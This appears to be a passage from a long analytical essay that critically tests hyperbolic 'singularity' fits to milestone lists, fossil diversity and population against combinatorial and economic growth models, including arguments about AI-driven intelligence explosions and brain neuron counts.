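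A milestone list could follow a hyperbola even if nothing had accelerated. Suppose that important events happen at a constant rate, but that an event's chance of getting onto the list is inversely proportional to its age. An event 1,000 years ago is then ten times less likely to appear than one 100 years ago. But there are also ten times as many years between 1,000 and 10,000 years ago as between 100 and 1,000, so both periods contribute the same number of listed events. The singularity falls in the compiler's own time, so someone who made such a list in the year 1000 would have found one around the year 1000.

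Defenders reply that independent lists give similar results. Korotayev says that he had serious doubts himself about the choice and dating of the milestones, and took the calculations seriously only after comparing Modis's list with Panov's. Both compilers say that neither knew of the other's work. Their sources do not overlap, as Modis used only Western works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were Russian. The lists also differ in content. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date in both, and between 400 million and 150,000 years ago Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven. Yet the curves are almost the same, with singularities two years apart.

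This rules out copying and makes it unlikely that one compiler's personal taste produced the curve, but it doesn't rule out a bias that both men shared. Both looked back from about the year 2000 and tried to cover everything from the first cells to their own time with a couple of dozen events. If two compilers disagree about which events mattered and still get the same curve, the curve may come from that shared task rather than from the events.

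The lists probably agree on the date for a simpler reason. Both have a milestone in 1950 and the next one in the 1990s. Each gap takes up about half of the time left before the singularity, so a gap of just over 40 years beginning in 1950 already puts the singularity around the 2030s. Earlier gaps shift that date by a few years.

Korotayev also points out that von Foerster's population curve has the same form and almost the same date, 2027. This is better evidence than a second list of milestones, because a population count doesn't depend on someone choosing which events to include. But it covers only two thousand years, so it cannot support the part of the milestone curve before humans, which matters most to the claim that life and technology follow a single law. A shared mechanism, such as the growing number of ways to combine existing parts, would need separate evidence.

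### A list that leads to 2106

A different list can move the date by most of a century. *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* (Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev, 2022) leaves out biology and starts its list 40,000 years ago. It divides the history of technology into four stages: hunting and gathering, farming and crafts, trade and industry, and a "scientific-cybernetic" stage that began in 1955. Each stage has six phases, and the start of each phase counts as a milestone.

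The phases that have already begun, up to the one that started in 1995, give a singularity in 2018. Since none occurred, the three authors conclude that technological progress has slowed. Their list supports this to some extent. The phase that began in 1929 lasted 26 years, but the next lasted 40, when the hyperbola required about 27.

They then add four future phases, beginning in 2030, 2055, 2070 and 2080. They estimate these dates from the earlier stages, because a given phase has taken up a similar share of each stage. The first phase, for example, took 33%, 29% and 32% of the first three stages, so the lengths of the phases already seen in the present stage suggest the lengths of the rest. With these forecasts included, the best fit becomes 3.32/(2106 − t). They prefer the 2106 date, and expect progress to speed up again from the 2030s, starting in medicine, as ageing societies spend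 more on health. By the end of the century, they expect ageing to slow progress.

The later date therefore depends on four guesses about the future, which follow from a theory of regular stages. R² is 0.98 for both dates, so it cannot help to choose between them. Korotayev is an author of the estimates for 2018, 2027, 2029 and 2106, so even one researcher using one method can get very different dates from different lists.

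This list also weakens the argument from independence. Grinin and colleagues note that seven of the eight revolutions Panov lists for the last 40,000 years involve major technological breakthroughs, and that much the same is true of Modis's recent milestones, so they are not surprised that all three curves look alike. The lists' recent entries, which determine the date, are largely different selections from the same well-known history of technology.

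### Three readings of the date

Several singularity dates have already passed. Panov's was 2004, that of Grinin and colleagues was 2018, and Sergey Grinchenko calculated 1981 from another series of evolutionary steps. *Making AI Inevitable* describes a prediction that the American historian Henry Adams made in 1909. He started from the doubling of coal extraction, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

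Kurzweil expects the acceleration to continue. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, he estimates that the rate of major technological shifts doubles about every ten years, and that there will be about a thousand times as much technological change in the twenty-first century as in the twentieth. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his predictions that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can do, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The first date happens to match Korotayev's fit to the Modis list, but Kurzweil did not get either date by extending the milestone curve, and Korotayev says Kurzweil never formally tried to extend it.

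Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. He argues that a new technology takes over each time, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, so overall progress keeps accelerating.

Korotayev reads the date as a sign of an inflection point, after which the pace of change slows. He argues mainly by comparison with population, which stopped growing hyperbolically in the early 1970s, decades before its own singularity date. He thinks technological and economic growth began to slow at about the same time, and dates the change to 1973. Panov reached a similar view and went on to study the slowing of scientific and technological progress. David LePoire, a Big History researcher, gives possible causes: more expensive energy, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics, and the need to spend more on the environment.

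A slowdown is more plausible than infinite change, but the milestone curve provides no evidence for one, because a hyperbola speeds up all the way to its singularity date and has no inflection point. The evidence for slowing comes from the comparison with population and from separate measures of growth. If the slowdown began in 1973, it would have been under way for more than 50 years by the time the curve reaches 2029.

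Modis thinks the whole history of change follows one S-curve and is already near its middle. In his fit, the pace of change peaked in the 1990s and will decline about as slowly as it rose. He replies to Kurzweil that a cascade of S-curves usually sits inside a larger S-curve, which also levels off. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and then there were almost none left to find.

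His own milestones barely support this reading, since the S-curve fits them only slightly better than unlimited acceleration does, and he calls this a weak argument. Because an S-curve is symmetrical, he also infers that the universe will end in roughly another 15 billion years, but 28 milestones are little evidence for such a claim.

### Modis's forecasts so far

The two fits predict very different dates for the milestones after the Internet. The accelerating curve puts the next three in about 2009, 2015 and 2018, while the S-curve puts the next one in 2033 and the one after that in 2078. Twenty years after his first article, Modis returned to the question in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. He saw no milestones at the accelerating curve's dates and took this as confirmation that there will be no singularity.

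His forecasts for particular trends are easier to check and have done worse. In 2012 he wrote that American economic growth would progressively slow from 2013. After inflation, the economy grew by about 2.4% a year between 2013 and 2024, compared with about 1.9% in the twelve years before. He put the ceiling for Internet use at 72% of people in the United States and 67% in the European Union, but use is now above 90% in both. He also expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to rise less than eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s. Poulson, the 2012 Intel processor he cited in support of the S-curve, had about 3 billion, while Apple's 2021 M1 Max had 57 billion.

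He had a notable success forecasting AIDS deaths. Other forecasts ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic, but he fitted an S-curve to data up to 1988 and predicted that the disease would level off at 2.3% of American deaths. Its share came close to that by 1995, before better drugs reduced it.

S-curves can therefore work well for a single process. They fail when something new raises the ceiling, as smartphones did for Internet use, and an early fit cannot show whether that will happen. Kurzweil makes roughly this point about cascades, but the failure of Modis's ceilings does not show that the overall pace keeps rising.

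The milestone forecast is hard to judge because nobody defined in advance what counts as a milestone. Korotayev's formula, continued from 1995, puts the next ones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2027. A supporter could fill the first three places with advances in AI: the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020, and the first "reasoning" models in 2024. Modis suggests that AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering might together form the single milestone he expects around 2033. A compiler can make the same events fit either curve by counting them separately or as one.

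## Mechanisms that biology and technology might share

If one law makes both life and technology accelerate, some mechanism must produce the same feedback in both, even though engineers plan and animals don't. Researchers have proposed several candidates. Species may create openings for further species, new things may arise by combining old ones, and both evolution and engineers may build on components that already work.

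### A hyperbola for marine animals

Leonid Grinin, Alexander Markov and Andrey Korotayev met in 2005 at a conference in Dubna, near Moscow. One talk in their session included a chart of China's population from 700 BCE to 1851, and another included a chart of the number of marine animal genera (groups of closely related species) over the past 542 million years. The curves looked so alike that the three began to search for a common explanation.

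Grinin, Markov and Korotayev (2015), in *Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History*, use the equation from the population models, with N now standing for the number of genera:

dN/dt = kN²

Here dN/dt is the number of genera that appear minus the number that die out, per million years. Their best fit for marine genera is

N = 183,320 / (37 − t)

where t is in millions of years from today, so past dates are negative. The curve gives about 320 genera 540 million years ago and about 5,000 today. They also fitted marine species and the genera of the continents:

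| Data | Curve becomes infinite (million years from now) | R² of hyperbola | R² of exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine genera | 37 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Marine species | 35 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Continental genera | 29 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| All genera | 30 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

Both types of curve have two adjustable constants, so neither has an unfair advantage. The hyperbola fits the marine data much better, but the land data only slightly better. According to a summary that *Evo-SETI* adapts from Wikipedia, the hyperbola also fits better than the logistic curve.

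The dates in the table are hard to reconcile with a single curve. The fits to milestones reach infinity in 2027 or 2029, but the fit to marine diversity does so 37 million years later. At best, the two follow the same type of equation with different constants.

### Genera as inventors

In the population models, more people produce more inventions, which allow the Earth to support more people. Markov and Korotayev suggest a similar feedback in the diversity of genera. When there are more genera, local communities contain more kinds of animals and become more stable. If one species becomes rare, its predators decline and its food recovers, which helps it come back. Genera therefore last longer, and diversity grows faster.

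New species can also create places for others to live, as corals do when they build reefs. Markov and Korotayev compare such species to inventors, because both raise the environment's carrying capacity. They call the whole process a "rather imperfect" analogue of collective learning, in which people build up knowledge by sharing it and passing it on.

The analogy holds only if the percentage growth rate rises steadily with the number of genera, and the fossil evidence is coarser than that. The same three authors report that diversity grew slowly in the Palaeozoic, which ended about 250 million years ago, faster in the Mesozoic, the age of the dinosaurs, and fastest in the 66 million years since. Growth therefore accelerated, but many curves could fit three average rates. It sped up in the Mesozoic mainly because fewer genera died out, and again afterwards mainly because more appeared. The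 authors conclude that two different feedbacks were probably at work, so even within biology the smooth hyperbola may hide a change of mechanism.

### The fossil record and rival explanations

Younger rocks preserve more fossils because erosion, heat and pressure have had less time to destroy them. Palaeontologists therefore find a larger share of the animals that lived 20 million years ago than of those that lived 400 million years ago. This alone would make diversity appear to accelerate. Living genera add to the effect. If a genus has one fossil from 50 million years ago and is still alive, palaeontologists can count it for the whole time in between. They can count an extinct genus only up to its last known fossil, though it may have died out much later.

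The fit is highly sensitive to this bias, because about 80% of the rise in the marine curve occurs in the last 120 million years. When palaeontologists correct for uneven sampling by comparing equal-sized samples from each period, the late rise usually becomes much smaller.

Grinin, Markov and Korotayev cite Powell and Kowalewski, who argued that biases in the fossil record might have created the apparent rise in local diversity, and Bush and Bambach, who found that the biases largely cancelled out and that the real rise was probably larger. This is a reasonable defence of the mechanism, which depends on local communities becoming more diverse, but not of the hyperbolic curve, because they fitted that to the global count.

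A model without growing feedback can also explain the late rise. *Post-extinction recovery of the Phanerozoic oceans and biodiversity hotspots* describes a model that simulates diversity region by region and includes the mass extinctions. It reproduces the main trends with logistic growth that stays so far below its ceiling almost everywhere that it is practically exponential. Less than 2% of the shallow seas over the continents ever came close to that ceiling. The late rise came from hotspots, which developed during a long period of stable conditions when the continents were at their most broken up. A plain exponential fits the marine data badly partly because it leaves out extinctions and moving continents, so its low R² is weak evidence against exponential growth in general.

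The evidence on whether genera help or hinder one another is mixed. *Diversity partitioning in Phanerozoic benthic marine communities* finds that diversity in small habitats rose along with diversity in whole rock formations, with no visible limit. It attributes this to more predation, more burrowing and wider use of habitats, which raised the number of species the sea could support. This explanation is close to what Markov and Korotayev propose, but the lack of a visible limit fits exponential growth as well as it fits hyperbolic growth.

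Foote, Edie and Jablonski (2024), in *Ecological structure of diversity-dependent diversification in Phanerozoic marine bivalves*, tested the relation directly on clams, mussels and their relatives. Among those living on the sea floor, new species appeared more slowly when there were already many, probably because they competed for space. Among those buried in the sediment, diversity made little difference. Hyperbolic growth requires the opposite, a growth rate that rises with diversity. But Foote and colleagues removed the long-term trend before making the comparison, so they could have missed a feedback that works over hundreds of millions of years. In the computer simulations of *Simulating macroevolutionary trends and open-ended evolution with a novel mechanistic multi-level approach*, competition for niches usually slows the growth of diversity, and growth without an apparent limit is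 rarer.

Marine animals became more diverse, probably at an increasing rate. The squared law could describe this, but exponential growth with extinctions and changing geography explains the fossil record at least as well.

### Growth by combining existing parts

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. A bicycle was in the adjacent possible once there were wheels, chains and steel tubes, but not before. If M is the number of things that exist now, the number after one more time step is

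M_next = M + A₁C(M,1) + A₂C(M,2) + … + A_M C(M,M)

C(M,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of M, and A_i is the fraction of those choices that produces something new. A fuller version subtracts things that disappear. Ten parts give 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations of any size, while twenty parts give 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. The number of things therefore grows slowly for a long time and then very rapidly. *The TAP equation* (2022) explains that this number stays finite at every step, and that only the continuous approximations reach infinity at a finite date.

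*Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) claims that this equation roughly describes the growing complexity of molecules over 13.8 billion years, of living species over 4 billion and of tools over 2.8 million, and so captures something fundamental. But all three series stay low for a long time and then rise steeply, and many equations produce that shape. A rough match to all three, on such different time scales, is weak evidence for any one equation.

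In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto are more specific about which combinations matter. For the milestone lists they allow combinations of every size, but make large ones harder by setting A_i proportional to α^i, where α is between 0 and 1. The sum then comes to almost exactly (1 + α)^M. In continuous time,

dM/dt = ν(1 + α)^M

where ν is a constant that sets the time scale. Each new milestone therefore multiplies the pace of change by 1 + α. If p stands for the pace, dM/dt, and β for ln(1 + α), differentiating gives

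dp/dt = βp²

so the pace follows the squared law, and its solution is

p = 1 / (β(t* − t))

This has the same form as Korotayev's fit. Bellina and his colleagues estimate α at 0.67 for Modis's list and 0.84 for Panov's, so each milestone speeds up change by 67% in the first list and 84% in the second.

This derivation is elegant, but it doesn't make the milestone curve much more credible. Its proponents allow every combination because they know of no specific mechanism behind the milestones. Taken literally, the equation treats milestones as parts, so the formation of the Milky Way, the first flowering plants and the fall of Rome would have to combine into new milestones. Panov's formula, in which each gap is a fixed fraction of the one before, gives the same curve without combining anything.

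For population they keep only the pairs. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs among N people, which is close to N²/2 when N is large, so

dN/dt = kN²

and the population itself is a hyperbola. They justify this choice by saying that reproduction takes two people. That can't be the real reason, because the number of births doesn't depend on the number of possible couples. If a country's population doubles, it has four times as many possible couples but, other things equal, only twice as many births. Pairs make more sense as people who exchange ideas, or as shorthand for the loop between population and technology.

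### One process or two

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto conclude that earlier authors, including Korotayev, "mistakenly equate" the hyperbolas of population and milestones. Population itself follows a hyperbola, whereas only the pace of milestones does, and their number grows very slowly. When the time left until the singularity halves, a hyperbolic population doubles, but on Korotayev's fit the list gains only about one milestone. World output follows a different equation again. Bellina and colleagues assume that it grows in proportion to output times population, and since output has risen roughly with the square of population, its growth exponent is 1.5.

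Two curves with similar shapes need not have the same cause, but their equations do not prove that the causes differ. If historians counted one milestone each time the population doubled, each doubling on the hyperbola would take half the time left before t*. Korotayev measures the pace as one divided by the gap to the next milestone, so he would get 2/(t* − t), which is close to his 2.054/(2029 − t). A single process could then produce both curves, one showing the population and the other how often it doubled. This might explain the last few thousand years, when there was a large human population to count, but it cannot explain the billions of years before people existed.

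### Why patents grow exponentially

Combination does not always lead to hyperbolic growth, even among inventions, where such growth should be easiest to see. The number of US patents rose quickly until about 1860 and has grown roughly exponentially since then.

Patent officials label each invention with codes for the technologies it uses. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto treat the codes as parts and the patents as combinations of them. With C codes, the number of patents is roughly proportional to (1 + α)^C, for a constant α. Up to 1980, the number of codes grew linearly, so the formula implies exponential growth in patents, with no singularity date.

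Each new milestone joins the stock of parts at once and so speeds up the next one, whereas new patents do much less to enlarge the stock of codes. The number of patents grew exponentially while the number of codes grew only linearly, so each patent added fewer codes, on average, than earlier ones. Combination therefore leads to a singularity only if its products become useful new parts fast enough.

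This is probably the most useful result for the wider debate, because it identifies something researchers can measure. The model takes the straight-line growth in codes from the data and doesn't explain it. Solé, Amor and Valverde had earlier explained the exponential by adding an ageing effect, which slows growth, to a model of combination. Patents are also an imperfect measure of technology, since the count gives a new kind of toothbrush the same weight as the transistor. The counterexample shows that combining parts need not cause hyperbolic growth, but it can't show that technology as a whole has grown exponentially.

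### Reusing what already works

In what biologists call "major evolutionary transitions", units that had lived separately became parts of a larger unit. Bacteria became components of complex cells, cells became components of animals, and insects became members of colonies. At each level, evolution could build on whole units that already functioned.

In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, Erden (2025) argues that this kind of reuse drives acceleration in both biology and technology. His evidence comes mostly from evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how changes in embryonic development affect evolution. The gene *Eyeless* normally starts eye development in a fruit fly's head. When a change in regulation activates it in the wing, an eye-like structure with light-sensitive cells grows there. The structure can't see because it lacks the necessary nerve connections, but the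 fly needed no new genes to build it.

Reuse also makes large changes safer. If a mutation lengthens a leg bone, the muscles, nerves and blood vessels don't need mutations of their own, because they grow in response to the bone. So evolution can produce a working longer leg in fewer steps. Engineers save work in a similar way when they put an existing camera chip into a new phone. Erden adds that new technology helps people gain knowledge, which leads to more technology.

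This is good evidence that reuse makes some new things easier to produce. A singularity date also requires the intervals between steps to shrink quickly enough. Intervals that halve each time, like the doubling times of a hyperbola, have a finite sum. Intervals of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also keep shrinking, but their sum is infinite, so they give no singularity date. Erden describes a singularity as a series of transitions, each adding a new level that controls the levels below, at intervals that shrink geometrically, which would give a finite sum. But he doesn't fit a curve, and he uses "exponential" loosely for any process that keeps speeding up.

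The intervals between Erden's own biological landmarks don't shrink in this way. At the midpoints of the ranges he gives, complex cells appeared about 1.5 billion years after the first cells, multicellular life 1.25 billion years after that, vertebrates 500 million years later, and the genus *Homo* another 500 million years later. Erden argues that each step brought a much larger gain in complexity than the last, but he gives no measurements of complexity that would test this.

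### Differences that a single law must absorb

Natural selection has no foresight. Mutations arise without regard to what an animal will need later, and a lineage cannot go through a long series of harmful stages to reach a better design. An engineer can build ten useless prototypes because the eleventh might work. In the combination model, engineers can choose which combinations to try, which changes A_i, the fraction that succeed. Erden points out that brains and immune systems also produce many variants and keep the successful ones, so human thought also involves trial and error. But people can run many of those trials in their heads and pass on the results.

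Copying is probably a bigger difference. An animal inherits genes from its parents, and what it acquires during its life does not enter those genes. Societies can copy from unrelated societies. Grinin and colleagues give the example of iron. Smiths in Asia Minor began to produce low-grade steel regularly in the middle of the second millennium BCE, and the Hittite kingdom guarded its monopoly. The technique spread anyway and changed farming, crafts and armies elsewhere.

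An inventor can combine parts from unrelated technologies, but a whale cannot take gills from a fish. Animals therefore cannot make most of the combinations in the equation, though some other forms of life can combine more freely. Bacteria pass genes to unrelated bacteria, which is one reason resistance to antibiotics spreads so quickly, and complex cells began when one kind of cell took in another. Grinin and colleagues note that such exchange of genes became rarer or more specialised as organisms became more complex. If evolution depended on combination, this should have slowed it just when, according to the milestone lists, it was speeding up.

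They also describe biological evolution as mostly additive, because new forms join the old, and recent social evolution as mostly substitutive, because new forms replace the old. Bacteria still thrive after four billion years, while transistors have replaced vacuum tubes in almost every use. A count of existing forms therefore measures something different in each domain.

The two curves also differ in speed. The marine curve currently grows by 2.7% per million years, while von Foerster's population curve grew by about 1.5% a year in 1960, roughly half a million times as fast. The equation dN/dt = kN² can fit both only because k can take any value, and nothing in the equation explains the values it takes.

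A defender of a shared law could measure time in cycles of the feedback loop instead of years. If a new genus takes five million years to arise and change its community, marine diversity grows by about 14% per cycle. If a cycle for humans is a generation of 25 years, the population in 1960 was growing by about 45% per cycle. Those rates are fairly close. But nobody has measured the cycle length for marine genera, and a figure chosen to make the rates agree would not be evidence for a shared law.

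### How much biology and technology share

The evidence supports a resemblance between biology and technology, and they plausibly share one mechanism. Both keep working parts and build new things from them, which can make change speed up. This mechanism can produce hyperbolic growth, exponential growth or something in between, depending on how the products feed back into the stock of parts.

The case for a shared equation is weaker. The squared law describes human population well for a few centuries, but it describes marine diversity well only if one accepts a disputed reading of the fossils. To show a shared mechanism, researchers would need to measure in both domains how much each new part speeds up the arrival of the next, and find that the results agree. So far they have mostly chosen a value for this effect that fits the curve.

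## How the number and quality of nodes enter the models

Economists have tried to measure how much progress a given amount of research produces, and whether each discovery makes the next one easier or harder. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, compared the leading growth models with the record of industrialised countries and proposed a different equation, which several recent models of AI progress now use. In the notation that Ord uses, this idea production function is

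dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is research effort (such as the number of researchers), and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

### Duplication and harder ideas

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress responds to more research effort at a given time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, and it takes four times as many researchers to double it. The usual reason for a λ below 1 is that researchers duplicate each other's work.

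The exponent β (beta) measures how strongly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Dividing the equation by A gives technology's percentage growth rate, δL^λ/A^β. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate forever. If β is 1, the growth rate they can produce halves each time technology doubles.

Two opposite effects determine β. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, calls one "standing on shoulders", because earlier discoveries help later researchers. He compares the other to fishing in a pond that holds only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. When β is between 0 and 1, each researcher makes more absolute progress as technology advances, but the percentage rate of progress per researcher falls. When β is above 1, absolute progress per researcher falls too.

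Kremer's equation, dT/dt = bTN, is the special case with λ = 1 and β = 0. Around 1990, Paul Romer and other economists also assumed β = 0, which implies that growth speeds up whenever the number of researchers rises. Jones found that between 1950 and 1993, American income per person stayed close to the trend of 1.8% annual growth that began in 1870, even though the number of scientists and engineers doing research in France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States rose more than eightfold. With β = 0 and λ = 1, growth should have become eight times as fast.

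If β is above zero, steady growth requires research effort to keep rising, and technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of effort. An eightfold rise in effort over 43 years is about 4.8% a year, while American incomes grew about 1.95% a year over almost the same period. If income is a fair measure of technology, β is therefore about 2.5 times λ. This figure is rough because schooling and investment also raised incomes.

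A positive β also means that when population stops growing, technology's percentage growth rate falls towards zero, although technology never stops improving. In Kremer's equation, that rate would stay constant.

### Number times quality

To bring nodes into the equation, write research effort as node number times node quality. Jones does much the same when he multiplies the number of people by their average "human capital", meaning the skills each person has acquired. Suppose that better technology raises the number of nodes in proportion to A^a and their quality in proportion to A^b. Then L grows as A^(a+b), and substituting this into the idea production function gives

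dA/dt = kA^(1 − β + λ(a+b))

The growth exponent is r = 1 − β + λ(a+b), so growth is hyperbolic when λ(a+b) is greater than β. (This condition is a derivation from Jones's equation, not a result that he published.) Technology has to enlarge research effort fast enough to outrun the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Some cases:

| What better technology does | a | b | Growth exponent r | Hyperbolic if |
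|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing for research effort | 0 | 0 | 1 − β | never, if β is above 0 |
| Feeds more people, in proportion to A | 1 | 0 | 1 − β + λ | λ > β |
| Feeds more people, in proportion to A³ | 3 | 0 | 1 − β + 3λ | 3λ > β |
| Runs more AI agents on the same chips | 1 | 0 | 1 − β + λ | λ > β |
| Runs the same number of AI agents faster | 0 | 1 | 1 − β + λ | λ > β |

For most of human history, better technology mainly raised the number of people, while the quality of their brains stayed about the same. The third row is Kremer's case, in which land is fixed and output rises with the two-thirds power of population. With λ = 1 and β = 2.5, r is 1.5, so growth is hyperbolic even though ideas are getting harder to find. Once richer families stop having more children, a falls to zero and hyperbolic growth is no longer possible unless quality rises instead.

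These numbers can be checked against von Foerster's population curve. If population grows as A^a and quality is fixed, the growth exponent of population is 1 + λ − β/a. The 1960 fit put it at 2.01. Since λ should not exceed 1, this requires almost no duplication and ideas that hardly got harder to find. The modern ratio of β to λ gives only about 1.2, even with λ = 1 and a = 3. Perhaps ideas were easier to find before 1950. Or perhaps better health, schooling and tools also raised the quality of each person, in which case b = 2.5 would bring the exponent back to 2. Population figures are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

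In Ord's labour explosion, computing power stays fixed, so AI labour rises in proportion to software efficiency, A, and a and b sum to 1. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.2 and there is a singularity date. With the two values swapped, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes longer than the last. The economy-wide ratio of β to λ, 2.5, would rule out hyperbolic growth here, but new ideas may be easier to find in AI software than in the economy as a whole. (A later section covers the measured values.) Ord regards the model as roughly a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

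### Twice as many or twice as good

Multiplying number by quality in the equation assumes that doubling the number of researchers has the same effect as making each of them twice as good. But λ is below 1 mainly because researchers duplicate each other's work, and a researcher who becomes twice as good does not start duplicating her own, so there is no obvious reason why the same exponent should apply to both number and quality.

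Suppose instead that quality has its own exponent, μ (mu):

dA/dt = δN^λ Q^μ A^(1−β)

The growth exponent is now 1 − β + λa + μb. With λ = 0.5, μ = 1 and β = 0.7, an AI company that uses every gain in efficiency to run more agents has an exponent of 0.8, so its progress slows down in percentage terms. If it uses the same gains to make each agent proportionally better, the exponent is 1.3, and there is a singularity date. Whether there is a singularity can therefore depend on an exponent that the usual model doesn't contain.

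The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice. According to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, he defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any current system across many general domains. It can improve by adding members or by organising them better.

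Speed is the easiest of the three to compare numerically. Suppose a project takes one person 100 days, including 10 days of steps that can't be divided among people. Ten people need 19 days, and a thousand people still need slightly more than 10. One person who works ten times as fast finishes in 10 days, and one who works a thousand times as fast finishes in under two and a half hours. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, concludes that a fast mind should do at least as well as a comparable group at anything. Groups also have to spend effort on communication. Their main advantage is that people with different knowledge try different approaches, though a fast mind could also try several in turn.

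Quality is harder to put into an equation because, unlike speed, it has no natural unit. Defining "twice as clever" as doing the work of two ordinary researchers assumes that more researchers can substitute for better ones, which is sometimes false. A million people who don't understand algebra will not produce a proof in algebraic geometry by dividing up the work.

Bostrom thinks any of the three forms could eventually build the other two. If so, the distinction matters more for how quickly such a system would develop than for what it could eventually achieve, and growth models are mostly about the pace of development.

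### Better minds or a more capable society

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that better individual minds could start an intelligence explosion. His main evidence is human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and he thinks most of the difference in ability comes from better "algorithms", the brain's ways of processing information. He sees no sign that each improvement took evolution much longer than the last. People have never been able to use their discoveries to speed up their neurons or redesign their brains, but an AI could rewrite its own software. In the notation above, b was close to zero throughout history, and AI would make it positive.

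The philosopher Magnus Vinding puts more weight on the combined abilities of society. People 20,000 years ago had brains at least as large as ours, so larger brains cannot explain the progress from stone tools to spacecraft. The number of people grew, as did their stored knowledge and above all their tools, which helped to make new tools. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, he argues that even a million times as many agents writing software would soon run into other bottlenecks, such as hardware production and energy. On this view, whether an intelligence explosion is possible depends on whether the whole economy can grow explosively.

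The historical record supports Vinding's account of how people made progress, but it is weak evidence about what better minds would do, because brains barely changed in those 20,000 years. Yudkowsky takes seriously the opposing argument that much of the gap between people and chimpanzees might come from language and larger populations, a one-off gain that a cleverer AI could not repeat. He answers that a species as young as ours is unlikely to have passed every such threshold already. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much passing the next one would add.

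Vinding's point about bottlenecks reveals a gap in the equation. Jones leaves physical capital out of the production of ideas to keep his model simple, so the model omits any delay while researchers wait for a laboratory or a chip factory. This matters more in some fields than in others. Yudkowsky points out that astronomers who thought twice as fast would mostly still be held back by limited telescope time. But most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, which suggests that thinking is scarcer than equipment there.

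Yudkowsky believes that science "scales extremely poorly" as it adds people, and that the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists. He favours the explanation that scientific institutions waste much of the extra effort, but also considers that problems may be getting harder or that discoveries may have to come one after another.

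Jones's data cannot settle this, because they constrain only the ratio of β to λ. The ratio of 2.5 fits λ = 1 and β = 2.5, but it also fits λ = 0.1 and β = 0.25. If AI agents coordinate well enough to reach λ = 0.8, the model with fixed computing power gives r = 1.55 for β = 0.25, which is well into hyperbolic growth. For β = 2.5, it gives r = −0.7, and progress slows even in absolute terms. So a large part of the disagreement over AI depends on why human science has slow returns.

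Yudkowsky offers as evidence that people combine badly a chess game that Garry Kasparov played in 1999 against "The World". More than 50,000 people took part over the Internet, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move and four young chess stars coordinating them. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. The World Team played far better than its best members could have played alone, but it still lost. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's online discussions, which substantially weakens the evidence. Most of the voters were also much weaker players, so they added little to the team's strength.

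### Neurons as nodes

Brains offer a test because biologists can count the nodes and compare species. Brain size alone is a poor guide to intelligence. A cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, but *Scientific American*'s "The Physical Limits to Genius" reports that the cow is no cleverer. Larger bodies have more muscle fibres to control and more skin to monitor, so biologists compare a species' brain with the size expected for its body. The human brain is 7.5 times as large as expected and the bottlenose dolphin's is 5.3 times as large, while the ox's is only half the expected size.

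Neuron counts explain more than brain mass does. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues surveyed 41 species of mammals and found that primates pack neurons unusually tightly. An owl monkey has about twice the brain mass of a marmoset and about twice as many neurons. In rodents, doubling brain mass adds only 60% more neurons, because the neurons get bigger as the brain grows. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and weighs 1.4 kilograms, whereas a rodent brain with that many neurons would weigh 45 kilograms.

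But the total number of neurons can also be a poor guide to intelligence. Elephants have about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as people, but 97% of them are in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement. Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke, neurobiologists at the University of Bremen, compared several traits across species in 2005. According to Roth, intelligence correlated tightly only with the number of neurons in the cortex (the brain's outer layer) together with the speed of their activity.

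Signal speed matters because larger brains have longer connections. A signal takes more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. Signals travel faster along thicker axons (the fibres that carry them between neurons), but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and increases signal speed by only about 40%. Larger brains also devote a larger share of their volume to wiring. They reduce the need for long connections by dividing into specialised areas, so some of the apparent sophistication of a large brain may just be a way of coping with its size.

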